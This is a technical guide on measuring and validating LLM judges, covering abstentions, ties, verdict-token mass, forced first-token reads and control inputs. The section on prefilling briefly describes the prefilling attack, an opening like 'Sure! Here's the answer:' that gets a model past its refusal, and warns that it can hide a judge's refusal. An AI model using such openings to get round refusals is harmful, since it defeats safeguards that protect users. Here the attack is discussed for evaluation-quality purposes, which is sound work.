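The developers then searched all the project's judging reports for the same stop reason and found it in all eight earlier reports on this benchmark. The same two prompts were missing for every model, so no model's results stood out as incomplete. The developers' reporting script now prints the number of scored items next to each average and counts the judge's refusals for each model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* recommends also recording the refusal rate per item, which would have shown a 100% rate for two prompts.

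### Judges that want another option

A judge can also avoid a decision without refusing the task, by giving a label for doubt that the prompt doesn't offer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked for a YES or NO on whether statements were factually correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "UNCLEAR" in four calls. Five judges also answered "UNCLEAR" when asked to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

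The benchmark counts "UNCLEAR" as malformed output, so it scores a judge that gives this answer under both wordings as inconsistent. This rule is reasonable for a study with fixed labels, but a developer should count such replies separately because an item that several judges call unclear may itself be faulty.

Many judges express doubt only if the prompt allows it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, first asked for a numerical score, then repeated the test with one change, which let the judge answer "N/A" if it could not properly evaluate the response. On one type of deliberately altered input, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL chose N/A nearly half the time. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, seldom used the option, so offering it does not ensure that a judge will take it.

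An N/A can also be a valid verdict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most of the LLM judges' abstentions came from one dataset of chatbot dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned one criterion, how well the chatbot recovers from its errors. In most dialogues that human raters marked N/A, the chatbot had made no error. N/A is the correct verdict for such dialogues, and the study counts these abstentions separately from failed calls.

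### What a tie can mean

Ties are harder to interpret than N/A because they are normal verdicts. A judge may declare a tie because two answers are equally good or because it is avoiding a choice. The pipeline may also have created the tie, for example by recording one when the judge gives contradictory verdicts for the two answer orders.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) interpret a tie according to how the two answers compare. In each pair, one answer is plain and the other has source labels or other citation-like decoration. Some pairs have identical content, so a tie is correct. In a second set of 100 pairs, the plain answer is only slightly more specific, and both human annotators preferred it in just one pair, so a tie reflects reasonable uncertainty. In a third set of 100, both answers reach the right conclusion, but the decorated one leaves out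 or weakens a step in the argument. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs, so a tie means the judge missed or ignored a real difference.

Zhao and colleagues then tested five prompts that told judges, with increasing strictness, to ignore citations. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer decorated with citations in 85.8% of the identical-content pairs built from the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. Stricter prompts reduced how often worse answers with citations won, from as much as 50.5% to zero. But they also led judges to declare ties on pairs from the third set, in some cases even before the strictest prompt. The same judges still chose a correct answer over an incorrect one at least 93.0% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would not have revealed the problem.

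The judges could detect differences between answers they had called ties. When one call removed the citation formatting from both answers but kept their substance, and a second call compared the results, judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. The extra ties therefore came mostly from the instructions. A judge told to put correctness first may have followed its instructions when it declared two correct answers equal. In that case the tie is a valid judgment, and the fault is that the rubric measures the wrong thing.

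The prompt can change tie rates greatly. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five open models 1,000 comparisons in which a tie was the right answer. One prompting scheme produced 824 to 937 ties per model, and another produced 710 to 840. A baseline prompt that required a winner produced none. Under that prompt, Gemma chose one side 540 times and the other 460 times, which looks like an ordinary close contest between two systems.

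If the pipeline runs each pair in both orders, it can separate stable ties from the rest. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) calls two "Equal" answers stable abstention and treats pairs with one "Equal" and one preference separately. It tested three judges with two prompt layouts each. In four of the six combinations, the summaries in stable ties were clearly more similar to each other than those in pairs with a winner. In the fifth, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.074), and the sixth had only one stable tie. On a second measure, which compares the meaning of sentences, the differences ranged from very small to moderate.

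Stable ties therefore tend to reflect the content. Stability alone doesn't prove this, because a judge that always answers "Equal" is also stable. Its ties would be no more common on similar pairs than on different ones, so comparing the similarity of tied and decided pairs would expose it. This comparison needs no human labels, but two summaries can be similar in wording and still differ in quality.

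### When judges avoid "conflicting evidence"

The opposite problem is a judge that picks a side when the prompt allows it not to. *Cherry-pick Override* studied this with judges that check factual claims against evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. Human annotators had selected the evidence, so a poor search could not explain a one-sided verdict.

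One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel chose a side on 28 of 150 claims labelled "conflicting" (18.7%). Four newer judges, tested individually, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of them. These rates are low estimates for ordinary use because the prompt described in detail when to answer "conflicting", told judges not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels, the rates rose to 59–64%. The panel also chose a side on 6 of the 35 claims labelled "insufficient".

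A follow-up test checked whether the judges had overlooked the conflict. Each judge saw the same claim and evidence in a new conversation and had to say whether there was material support on both sides, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged the claim correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed the study's validity checks for this test, so their results are not reliable. The test also doesn't prove that the first two were aware of the conflict when they gave their verdicts, because the new question drew attention to it.

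Two obvious remedies had drawbacks. Asking the judges to list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding helped three of the four, but for GPT-5.6 Terra it removed 17 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and added 11 false reports of conflict elsewhere. Voting can also override a correct hedge. In 13 of the 27 panel errors with a full set of votes, two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side. Answering "conflicting" whenever any panel member did so reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims to 10.0%, but lowered accuracy on clear claims from 78% to 67%.

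Most of these verdicts are probably wrong rather than invalid, since the judge read the evidence but gave one side too much weight. Some may be correct. When two reviewers relabelled 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two different ones, so the exact rates depend heavily on the dataset's labels. The results are still a good reason not to treat a low abstention rate as proof that every item had a clear answer.

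### What an evaluation should report

Researchers rarely report how they handled these outcomes in published evaluations. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 papers and found that researchers sometimes excluded ties, refusals and invalid outputs, sometimes merged them into a valid label, and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

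The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a judge marks 100 rubric criteria as met or not met, with a third option, "cannot assess". It decides 80 of them and agrees with human graders on 72. It answers "cannot assess" on the other 20, of which the graders marked 12 as met and 8 as not met. There are three common ways to compute its accuracy:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Calculation | Accuracy |
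|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 72/80 | 90% |
| Count as "not met" | (72 + 8)/100 | 80% |
| Keep as a third label | 72/100 | 72% |

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that these figures measure different things. The first describes only the items the judge decided, and it applies to the rest only if the judge's abstentions are unrelated to how well it would have done on them. The second includes credit for eight verdicts the judge never reached.

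Counting an abstention as "not met" can also raise or lower the score of the response being graded, depending on the criterion. If the criterion awards points for a correct explanation, the response loses those points. If it deducts points for dangerous instructions, the response avoids the deduction. A judge that declines to assess dangerous material would therefore give the most dangerous responses no penalty under that criterion.

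Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that evaluators report the rating scale, how they treated abstentions and ties, the coverage, the full table of judge verdicts against human labels, and the level at which they averaged the results. In the example, they would report 80% coverage together with 90% accuracy on the covered items. Evaluators should also break down the uncovered items by cause. Sonnet's 58.3% coverage on the relevance task, for example, does not separate refusals, which call for a different judge or human graders, from malformed replies, which a better prompt might prevent.

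## Verdict-token mass: did the judge mean to answer?

A first-token readout produces no text, so software cannot check it for a refusal or a broken format. But the total probability of the allowed verdicts, which renormalising discards, measures how likely the judge was to begin with a verdict.

### Mass and share

Let p(v) be the probability of token v at the position where the pipeline reads the verdict. The verdict-token mass is the sum over all allowed verdict tokens:

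M = Σ p(v)

With two labels, X and Y, most pipelines keep only the renormalised share:

share of X = p(X) / (p(X) + p(Y))

Suppose a judge comparing answers X and Y gives "To" a probability of 0.90, "X" 0.03, "Y" 0.01 and all other tokens together 0.06. X's share of the verdict-token mass is 0.03/0.04, or 75%, which looks like a fairly confident vote, but the mass itself, M, is only 4%. The judge was about to write something like "To compare these responses, ...". Probabilities of 0.72 for "X" and 0.24 for "Y" would give the same 75% share with an M of 96%.

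The literature uses similar names for different quantities. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) proposed the measure for multiple-choice questions in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* and called it probability mass on answer choices. Guo and colleagues call it option mass. But in *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) use a judge's "token mass" to mean the renormalised share of YES against NO, which is the number M is supposed to check. The formula shows which quantity a paper is reporting.

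M also differs from the compliance rate, which depends only on the most probable token. If "To" has probability 0.40, X 0.35 and Y 0.25, M is 60% but the judge would not begin with a verdict. If X has 0.30, Y has 0.05 and the rest is spread thinly over many other tokens, the judge counts as compliant even though M is only 35%. With two verdict tokens, an M above two thirds guarantees compliance, because at least one verdict then has a probability above one third and every other token has less than that.

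Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when the missing probability could change the winner. Their concern was that a model might divide its probability among different wordings of one answer, such as "bath" and "whirlpool bath". If the top choice has 0.55 and the second 0.35, the missing 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so the top choice would win even if all the missing probability belonged to its rival. In general, the winner is safe if

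1 − M < p(top) − p(second)

For the judge that was about to write "To", the missing probability of 0.96 is far larger than the gap of 0.02. The same test works for judges that would have given an explanation before their verdict, as long as any reply that starts with a verdict also ends with that verdict.

### Measuring the mass

The first step is to list every form in which the judge might write each verdict. A tokenizer often has separate tokens for "A" with and without a leading space, and for the lower-case versions. Some models tend to open with a bracket. Guo and colleagues found this problem in lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates a model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer is true. The prompt labels the options (A) True and (B) False, but the library reads the probability of the word "True". Each of three Qwen3 models was most likely to open with one of the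 bracketed letters on at least 463 of 500 trivia questions. The words "True" and "False" together had a median mass of at most 0.00000005, because the models were answering with the letters instead.

A list of accepted tokens can also be too broad. Gulati and Wunder found that a naive rule accepting every token that starts with "no" matches 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". In their data, exact and prefix matching ranked answers almost equally well. The extra tokens could matter more in a prompt where the judge is likely to open with "Not" or "Now".

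The label A can be misread because it is also a word. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token readout would score as a vote for A. They call this error misinterpretation, and also counting lower-case "a" as a vote for A makes it more likely. X and Y are safer labels because neither is a common English word.

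Guo and colleagues recommend tokenising each verdict as a continuation of the actual prompt, because it may split into different tokens when tokenised alone. They count each first token once, even if several verdicts share it. With Phi-3, all five numbers the prompt allowed began with the same token, so the mass could be high even though the first token could not distinguish 10 from 90. For verdicts longer than one token, the mass of their first tokens is only an upper limit on the probability of the complete verdicts.

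With constrained decoding, the pipeline has to compute M before it masks the forbidden tokens. Afterwards the permitted tokens always sum to one.

The next step is to run the judge on real items, sort them by M, and have the judge write full replies for those at the low end. Reading these replies shows whether the judge was refusing, reasoning, answering another question or giving its verdict in a form missing from the list, and it also helps in choosing a threshold. Guo and colleagues call it collapse when the median mass over a set of items is below 0.5. On the forecasting prompt described earlier, where Qwen3-4B answered a quoted question before giving its forecast, its median mass was about 10⁻¹⁵, far below any sensible threshold.

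At the other extreme, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* reports that the five digits in its summary-rating prompt had a total probability of at least 0.9997 in every run, so renormalising barely changed the scores. This result takes one sentence to report and rules out the main objection to a first-token readout.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold on verdict-token mass to every response. Their benchmark measures whether training a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it misbehave elsewhere. The judge has to reply with a number from 0 to 100, or with the word REFUSAL if the model being tested declined to answer. The scoring code sums the probabilities of all valid numbers (the numeric mass), then adds the probability of the refusal token to get the decisive mass. If the decisive mass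 is below 0.25, they exclude the response from the main analysis and report it separately. Otherwise, they record a refusal if the refusal token's probability exceeds the numeric mass, and a probability-weighted mean score if it does not. Without the REFUSAL option, a low total could mean either that the model declined the request or that the judge could not score the response.

A threshold of 0.25 still admits scores based on less than half of the probability. Before choosing their judges, Domingues and colleagues measured how well several candidates agreed with human labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.74 over the whole labelled set, but only 0.22 on responses where most of the probability lay outside the numbers. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.62 to 0.32. This is weak evidence, because the low figures come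 from about 20 responses each and such responses may be harder to judge. Still, it suggests generating a full reply for these items instead of trusting the renormalised score.

The share can be informative even when M is low. When Guo and colleagues renormalised "True" against "False" in the lm-polygraph prompt, the resulting share ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 86% of the time on the trivia questions, although the two words had almost no probability. The renormalised forecasts from their other prompt did so 49% of the time, no better than chance. M was tiny in both cases, so only a comparison with known answers could show which share was informative. Most pipelines have no known answers for the items they score, so a low M is reason enough to withhold a verdict until the judge has written one.

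### When the API hides the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight judge can read the whole token distribution, but commercial APIs return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, often 20, and sometimes return none. Gulati and Wunder simulated a limit of 20 on their own models and recorded a score of 0.5 when neither YES nor NO was among the 20. This happened on at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any of their six tests, and the limit had almost no effect on the results. In another pipeline, this fallback score could be common, and it would be indistinguishable from the score of a judge evenly split between YES and NO.

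A limited list is more of a problem for the share than for M, which the pipeline can bound. Every verdict token that the API returns counts towards M, and the missing ones cannot have more probability than the returned tokens leave over:

M(returned) ≤ M ≤ M(returned) + 1 − (sum of all returned probabilities)

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) prints a real list of this kind, for a reply that graded research quality in stars. At the first position, ChatGPT returned five tokens:

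| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Score" | −0.256 | 77.4% |
| two asterisks (bold type) | −1.506 | 22.2% |
| "I" | −6.131 | 0.22% |
| "Based" | −7.131 | 0.08% |
| "3" | −7.381 | 0.06% |

Only the last of the five is a grade. Their probabilities sum to 99.98%, so M must be between 0.06% and 0.09%. A pipeline that renormalised over the grades in the list would give "3" 100%. The reply was "Score: 3" followed by a star, so this judge did grade the paper. The grade was the fourth token instead of the first, and the pipeline should have read it there.

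Domingues and colleagues found that the OpenAI models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 return at most five log-probabilities per position, down from 20 for the previous generation. On some refusals, the list contains only the refusal token and no numeric scores. The original GPT-5 models return no log-probabilities for these requests, and GPT-6 Astra rejects any request for them. The study therefore excluded all of these models as judges, without testing how well they judge.

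The compliance rate can still be measured in some of these cases. A pipeline can turn off the model's reasoning mode, generate one token at temperature zero and check whether that token is an allowed verdict. If the provider doesn't permit that either, the pipeline has to generate and parse a reply.

### What a forced read returns

Villuri and colleagues tested what happens when a pipeline reads a verdict from a judge that was about to write something else. The judges were five open models with at most 8 billion parameters (Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). They compared pairs of responses from the benchmarks JudgeBench (620 pairs, mostly on technical questions) and LLMBar (419 pairs, on following short instructions). Every pair appeared in both orders, and the prompt ended with "Answer with exactly one character". The labels were X/Y, A/B or 1/2.

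Villuri and colleagues obtained the judge's verdict on each prompt in two ways. The forced read took the label with the higher logit at the first token position. For the generated verdict, the judge wrote up to 500 tokens, and if the parser found no decision, it tried again with up to 1,500. Villuri and colleagues called a pair compliant if the judge's most probable first token was a label in both orders.

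The table covers eight of their ten conditions. A flip means the judge preferred a different response after the two swapped places. The last column uses the first token on compliant pairs and the generated verdict on the others, so it must match the forced read when compliance is 100%.

| Judge | Benchmark | Labels | Compliance | Flips, forced read | Flips, combined readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
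| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

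Compliance is hard to predict, so a developer can't rely on a rate from someone else's paper. Qwen3-8B began with a label on every LLMBar pair but on only half of the JudgeBench pairs, whose technical questions invite step-by-step work. Changing its labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised compliance by 17 percentage points. The largest Qwen3 model complied less than the two smaller ones. Llama-3.1-8B complied on 99.8% of pairs here, but Cappelletti and colleagues found that it began with a valid letter on only 9.5% of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

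The table also shows why compliance alone is a poor basis for choosing labels. Labels 1 and 2 made Qwen3-8B comply more often and answer sooner than X and Y did, but they also made its verdicts depend more on the order, flipping on 78.3% of pairs in the combined readout, compared with 51.1% for X and Y.

The judge would not have begun with a label in both orders on 924 pairs, all from Qwen3 models on JudgeBench. The forced read flipped on 829 of them (89.7%) and the generated verdict on 439 (47.5%), a difference of 42 points (95% confidence interval 36.5 to 46.7).

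With two labels and no ties, a flip means the judge chose the same position both times. On 827 of the 829 pairs, that was the first position. So a forced read from an uncommitted judge mostly reflects which response came first in the prompt. Such a judgment is invalid because swapping the responses would leave the label unchanged.

The generated verdicts on these pairs were not much better as judgments. Villuri and colleagues report that both readouts were close to chance accuracy on these pairs, and two coin tosses would also produce a flip half the time. Writing a reply gives the judge an opportunity to decide, but the pairs it is less likely to answer at once may be the ones it can't decide.

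This explains why accuracy hardly changed. The two readouts differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other, which gives the same 50% as guessing. Villuri and colleagues conclude that a forced read misleads people who audit a judge for position bias far more than it misleads people who use its verdicts. That is true only if the order is balanced. A pipeline that always puts the new model's response first would credit that model with a win on nearly every uncommitted pair.

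The main result rests on one model family, because Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini produced only 19 uncommitted pairs between them. The prompt asked for a single character, and a prompt that invites an explanation would probably lower compliance. The study also left out pairs on which a judge reached no verdict within 1,500 tokens. All of these were uncommitted, so including them might have increased the effect.

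The combined readout is cheap. Over all ten conditions, the judge had to write a reply for only 1,678 of 11,596 prompts, a saving of 85.5%. In the least compliant condition the saving was still 58.9%. The cost is that some judges open with one label and then change their minds. Villuri and colleagues let four judges continue writing on 300 compliant pairs each and compared the first token with the final verdict:

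| Judge | Reversed | Share of parsed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15 of 271 | 5.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14 of 257 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 285 | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 300 | 0.0% |

In a typical reversed reply, the judge opens with X, reasons for a while and concludes that Response Y is better. Neither M nor the compliance rate can detect this, because the judge was about to write X. Phi-3.5-mini began with a label on 97.1% of pairs and still had one of the highest reversal rates. A developer who wants to use first-token verdicts should therefore let the judge finish a few hundred compliant replies and count the reversals.

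### High mass without a judgment

A high M shows that the judge was likely to write a label, but not that the label depends on what the judge was given to assess. Llama-3.1-8B began with a label on almost every pair, but it is also the model behind the judge mentioned earlier that always named a winner between two empty answers.

In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) give a more detailed example. They asked models which of two descriptions, A or B, matched a video of an object hidden under shuffled cups or of a set of switches. Each test used two videos with the same first and last frames and the same two descriptions. Only the events in between differed, so A was right for one video and B for the other. A model passed if it answered correctly for both. A model that guesses at random passes 25% of the time, and one that gives the same answer twice never passes.

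Weng and Huang took care to read the verdict in the right place. They first had each model write short answers, to find the position where it puts the letter. With a video in the prompt, A and B together had at least 87% of the probability at that position for all four models. A mass check would have raised no alarm, but the pass rates were very low:

| Model | Verdict read directly | Verdict after written reasoning |
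|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 25.0% |

Without reasoning, the models usually chose the same letter for both videos in a pair. They were right about half the time on single videos, which could be mistaken for the score of a weak judge, but the paired test shows that the evidence rarely changed the verdict. The evidence had some influence on Qwen: the difference between its scores for A and B moved in the right direction in 72.5% of comparisons, but rarely far enough to change the letter.

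Letting the models generate up to eight tokens was not enough to solve this. Pass rates stayed about as low as for the direct reading, except that Qwen reached 15.8%. Weng and Huang also cut off each model's reasoning at different points and read the verdict there. The decision formed as the models wrote out their reasoning, with three of them still below 20% after 64 tokens but at 62% to 84% after 256.

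Once a judge has written its reasoning, its verdict is almost fully determined. *Cherry-pick Override*, the study of judges that take sides on conflicting evidence, had the judge write its reasoning before filling in a verdict field with four possible labels. Across 279 replies, the median probability of the verdict given was 1.000 and the minimum was 0.99998. These included 57 replies that took a side on a conflicting claim, and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of them.

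M can't be lower than the probability of the chosen verdict, so it was also above 0.9999 in every reply. A value that high doesn't show whether the judgment was careful, because M would be just as high if the judge had reasoned about the wrong question or decided without reading the answers, as long as its text ended in a clear choice. The token's probability is equally poor evidence of whether the verdict is correct. For judges that reason first, the mass check confirms only that the software is reading the right position.

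The study first tried asking for only one letter so that the verdict would come at the start, but this didn't help. The judge's main alternatives to its chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of words, while the other three verdicts had log-probabilities between −24 (a chance of about one in 26 billion) and −30. The letter also wasn't always the first token.

Written reasoning does not always improve accuracy either. On natural videos, where the models first had to find the event in question, Weng and Huang found no significant gain for any of the four models. When the false description claimed that the event never happened, reasoning lowered Qwen's accuracy by 23.5 percentage points. So the choice between the two readouts should depend on which works better for the task, even though M is informative for only one of them.

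### Prefilling the reply

A pipeline can try to raise M instead of detecting when it is low. In prefilling, the pipeline writes the first words of the judge's reply, such as "The correct option is:", and reads the next token. The model continues from these words as if it had generated them, usually with a label.

Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on eight open models that answered multiple-choice questions. For four of them, they report how often the most probable token in the entire vocabulary was a valid letter on MMLU:

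| Model | Without prefilling | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Prefilling almost completely solved the problem for Llama and Qwen, but more than half of Phi-4's readings were still forced. On a benchmark of social situations, prefilling even lowered Mistral-Nemo's rate from 56.5% to 53.9%. A pipeline that uses prefilling therefore still has to measure M or compliance afterwards.

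The accuracy of the usual first-token readout also rose, by an average of 1.8 to 25.9 points across 14 benchmarks. Instructing the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options was less reliable. On MMLU, it raised Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo from 65.1% to 58.1%. These benchmarks test question answering, though, and Villuri and colleagues suggest prefilling as a plausible remedy for judges but did not test it on them.

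Guo and colleagues prefilled the reply to their forecasting prompt with "Out of 100 such readers, about", which leaves only a number to fill in. The median verdict-token mass rose from below one half to above it for all nine models they tested. On three Qwen3 models, the forecasts ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 62% of the time, up from 49%. Prefilling repaired the readout by moving it from the quoted question to the intended one, but the forecasts were still weak.

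More probability mass on the answer choices does not always mean higher accuracy. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the choices in the prompt and added a solved example, the older models OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie became far more likely to produce one of the choices, but their accuracy dropped substantially.

Prefilling can also hide a judge's refusal. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted the method from the prefilling attack, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse to write. A prefilled opening may likewise get a judge to grade a dangerous response it would have declined to grade. The pipeline would then record a verdict with a high M and no sign of the refusal. Prefilling also prevents the judge from reasoning first, which the models in the cup-and-switch test badly needed to do.

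Both problems are easier to see if the pipeline measures M twice on a sample of items, with and without the prefilled words. If the prefilled words raise M from almost zero to almost one on an item, the judge would otherwise have written something else. Letting the judge write a full reply to that item without the prefilled words shows whether they only removed a preamble or suppressed a refusal.

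## Control inputs and inputs the judge cannot assess

A judge can put almost all of its probability on an allowed verdict even when that verdict doesn't depend on the answers. Control inputs test for this because the developer knows the right outcome in advance. For example, if two answers are identical, a verdict for A must come from something other than their content, such as A's position in the prompt.

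### Clones, empty answers and positive controls

| Control | What the judge receives | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact clone | The same ordinary answer twice | A tie |
| Empty input | Two empty answers, or one empty answer to score | A tie, or the lowest score |
| Positive control | A plainly better answer and a worse one | The better answer wins |

The clone test works only if the prompt allows a tie. Otherwise, clones show only which position the judge leans towards.

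Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They gave each of three judges 120 pairs of identical answers: 40 with ordinary text, 40 empty and 40 with only whitespace. All three judges declared a tie on every pair with ordinary text. On the other 80 pairs, the Llama-3.1-8B judge always named a winner.

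Pooling these results gives the Llama judge a false preference rate of 80/120, or 67%. The judge never invented a difference between ordinary answers in this test, but a reader who saw only the pooled rate would conclude that it often does. The distinction also affects the repair, because a pipeline can reject empty answers before they reach the judge, whereas a judge that prefers one of two identical essays needs replacing. The 80 failures are also weaker evidence than 80 failures on different prompts would be, because each group of 40 repeated a single prompt at temperature zero.

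For their positive controls, Usami and colleagues wrote answers to ten tasks with five requirements each. An answer that met four requirements met the same three as the answer below it, plus one more. When the better answer met just one more requirement, the Llama judge chose it 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. With a gap of five requirements, all three chose it every time. Controls with large gaps therefore detect only a judge that almost ignores the content, and a developer needs small gaps to find out how fine a difference the judge can detect.

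### What zero out of 102 proves

The main experiment by Usami and colleagues used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with better and worse answers. The judge made three comparisons per task under each of the two judging prompts from the Devstral test described earlier. One compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself, and the other two compared it with a worse answer of similar length, once in each order. The neutral prompt called for a tie if the answers were substantially equivalent, and the strict prompt called for a tie unless one was materially better. A judge counted as useful if the lower 95% confidence bound on the rate at which it chose the better answer was at least 75%.

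| Judge | Prompt | Clone preferences | Better answer chosen | Lower bound | Ties (of 204) | Wrong choices (of 204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | 14 | 28 |

All four combinations made no errors on clones, but both strict ones missed the usefulness threshold. For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt prevented 19 wrong choices but also 48 correct ones. That could be worthwhile if a wrong choice does far more damage than a tie. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt reduced correct choices and increased wrong ones. This combination missed the threshold by only half a percentage point, so the result justifies further testing but doesn't prove that the judge is useless.

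Zero observed preferences do not mean that the true rate is zero. If a judge prefers one of two clones with probability p, the chance of seeing no preference in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 2.9% for n = 102 and 7.2% for the 40 ordinary clones in the smaller experiment. Getting it below 5% requires at least 59 clones without a single preference. The calculation also assumes that the test items resemble those the judge will be given in use.

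When Usami and colleagues repeated the test with newer judges, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt preferred one of the clones in 2 of 102 cases, or 2.0%. The same formula gives an upper bound of 6.0%, so the judge did not meet the study's requirement of a rate below 5%, though it easily passed the usefulness test. Qwen3.8 passed both tests with both prompts, so a strict prompt does not always make a judge miss the threshold.

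A judge that always answers "tie" would pass the clone test however many items it included. Only the positive control would expose this judge, and only if the developer counts ties as misses. Software checkers can fail in a similar way. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. On one class of tasks, the programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attempts to cheat and only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

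An average over many kinds of task can hide poor performance on one of them. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B showed no clone preference on 485 items, which lowers the upper bound to 0.6%, and it passed the usefulness test overall. But on tasks that require following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons with the strict prompt and 91 of 154 with the neutral one. Positive controls should therefore come from the same kinds of task as the real items.

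Clones are also an easy test, since a judge could pass by noticing that the two texts match. A harder test uses two different answers of equal quality, but it is difficult to establish that two pieces of prose are equally good. Usami and colleagues had 51 such pairs and left them out of their results because nobody had independently checked them. They could check equivalence in code, so they built 96 small problems, each with a correct program, a differently written program that does the same thing and a faulty program, and ran every program on every permitted input. Three judges (Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super) declared a tie on every clone and every equivalent pair, and all three passed the usefulness test. The programs came from eight simple templates, so the result is weak evidence about harder code, but it shows that a judge can avoid false preferences without overusing ties.

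### Hiding controls among real items

Controls are most informative when the judge meets them under the same conditions as the real items. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, mixed 45 control answers into an evaluation of a small first-aid model. Four judges (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) scored every answer from 0 to 5. The controls had to score within these ranges:

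| Control answer | Permitted score |
|---|---|
| The medically reviewed reference answer | 4–5 |
| Clear-sounding but unhelpful advice | 0–3 |
| Only an instruction to call emergency services | 0–2 |
| An answer with one planted dangerous instruction | 0–1 |

All four judges scored all 45 controls within range. The controls helped to explain why the best version of the first-aid model averaged only 2.51. The judges gave every reference answer a 5, which suggests that the low average was not simply due to harsh scoring. However, this control was easy because the judges' prompt included the reference, so they could recognise an exact copy without knowing any first aid.

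On real answers, any two of the judges gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time, although they were within one point at least 92% of the time. Passing the controls showed that the judges could tell good advice from dangerous advice, but not that they could reliably separate a 2 from a 3. By the formula above, no failures in 45 controls is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6.4%.

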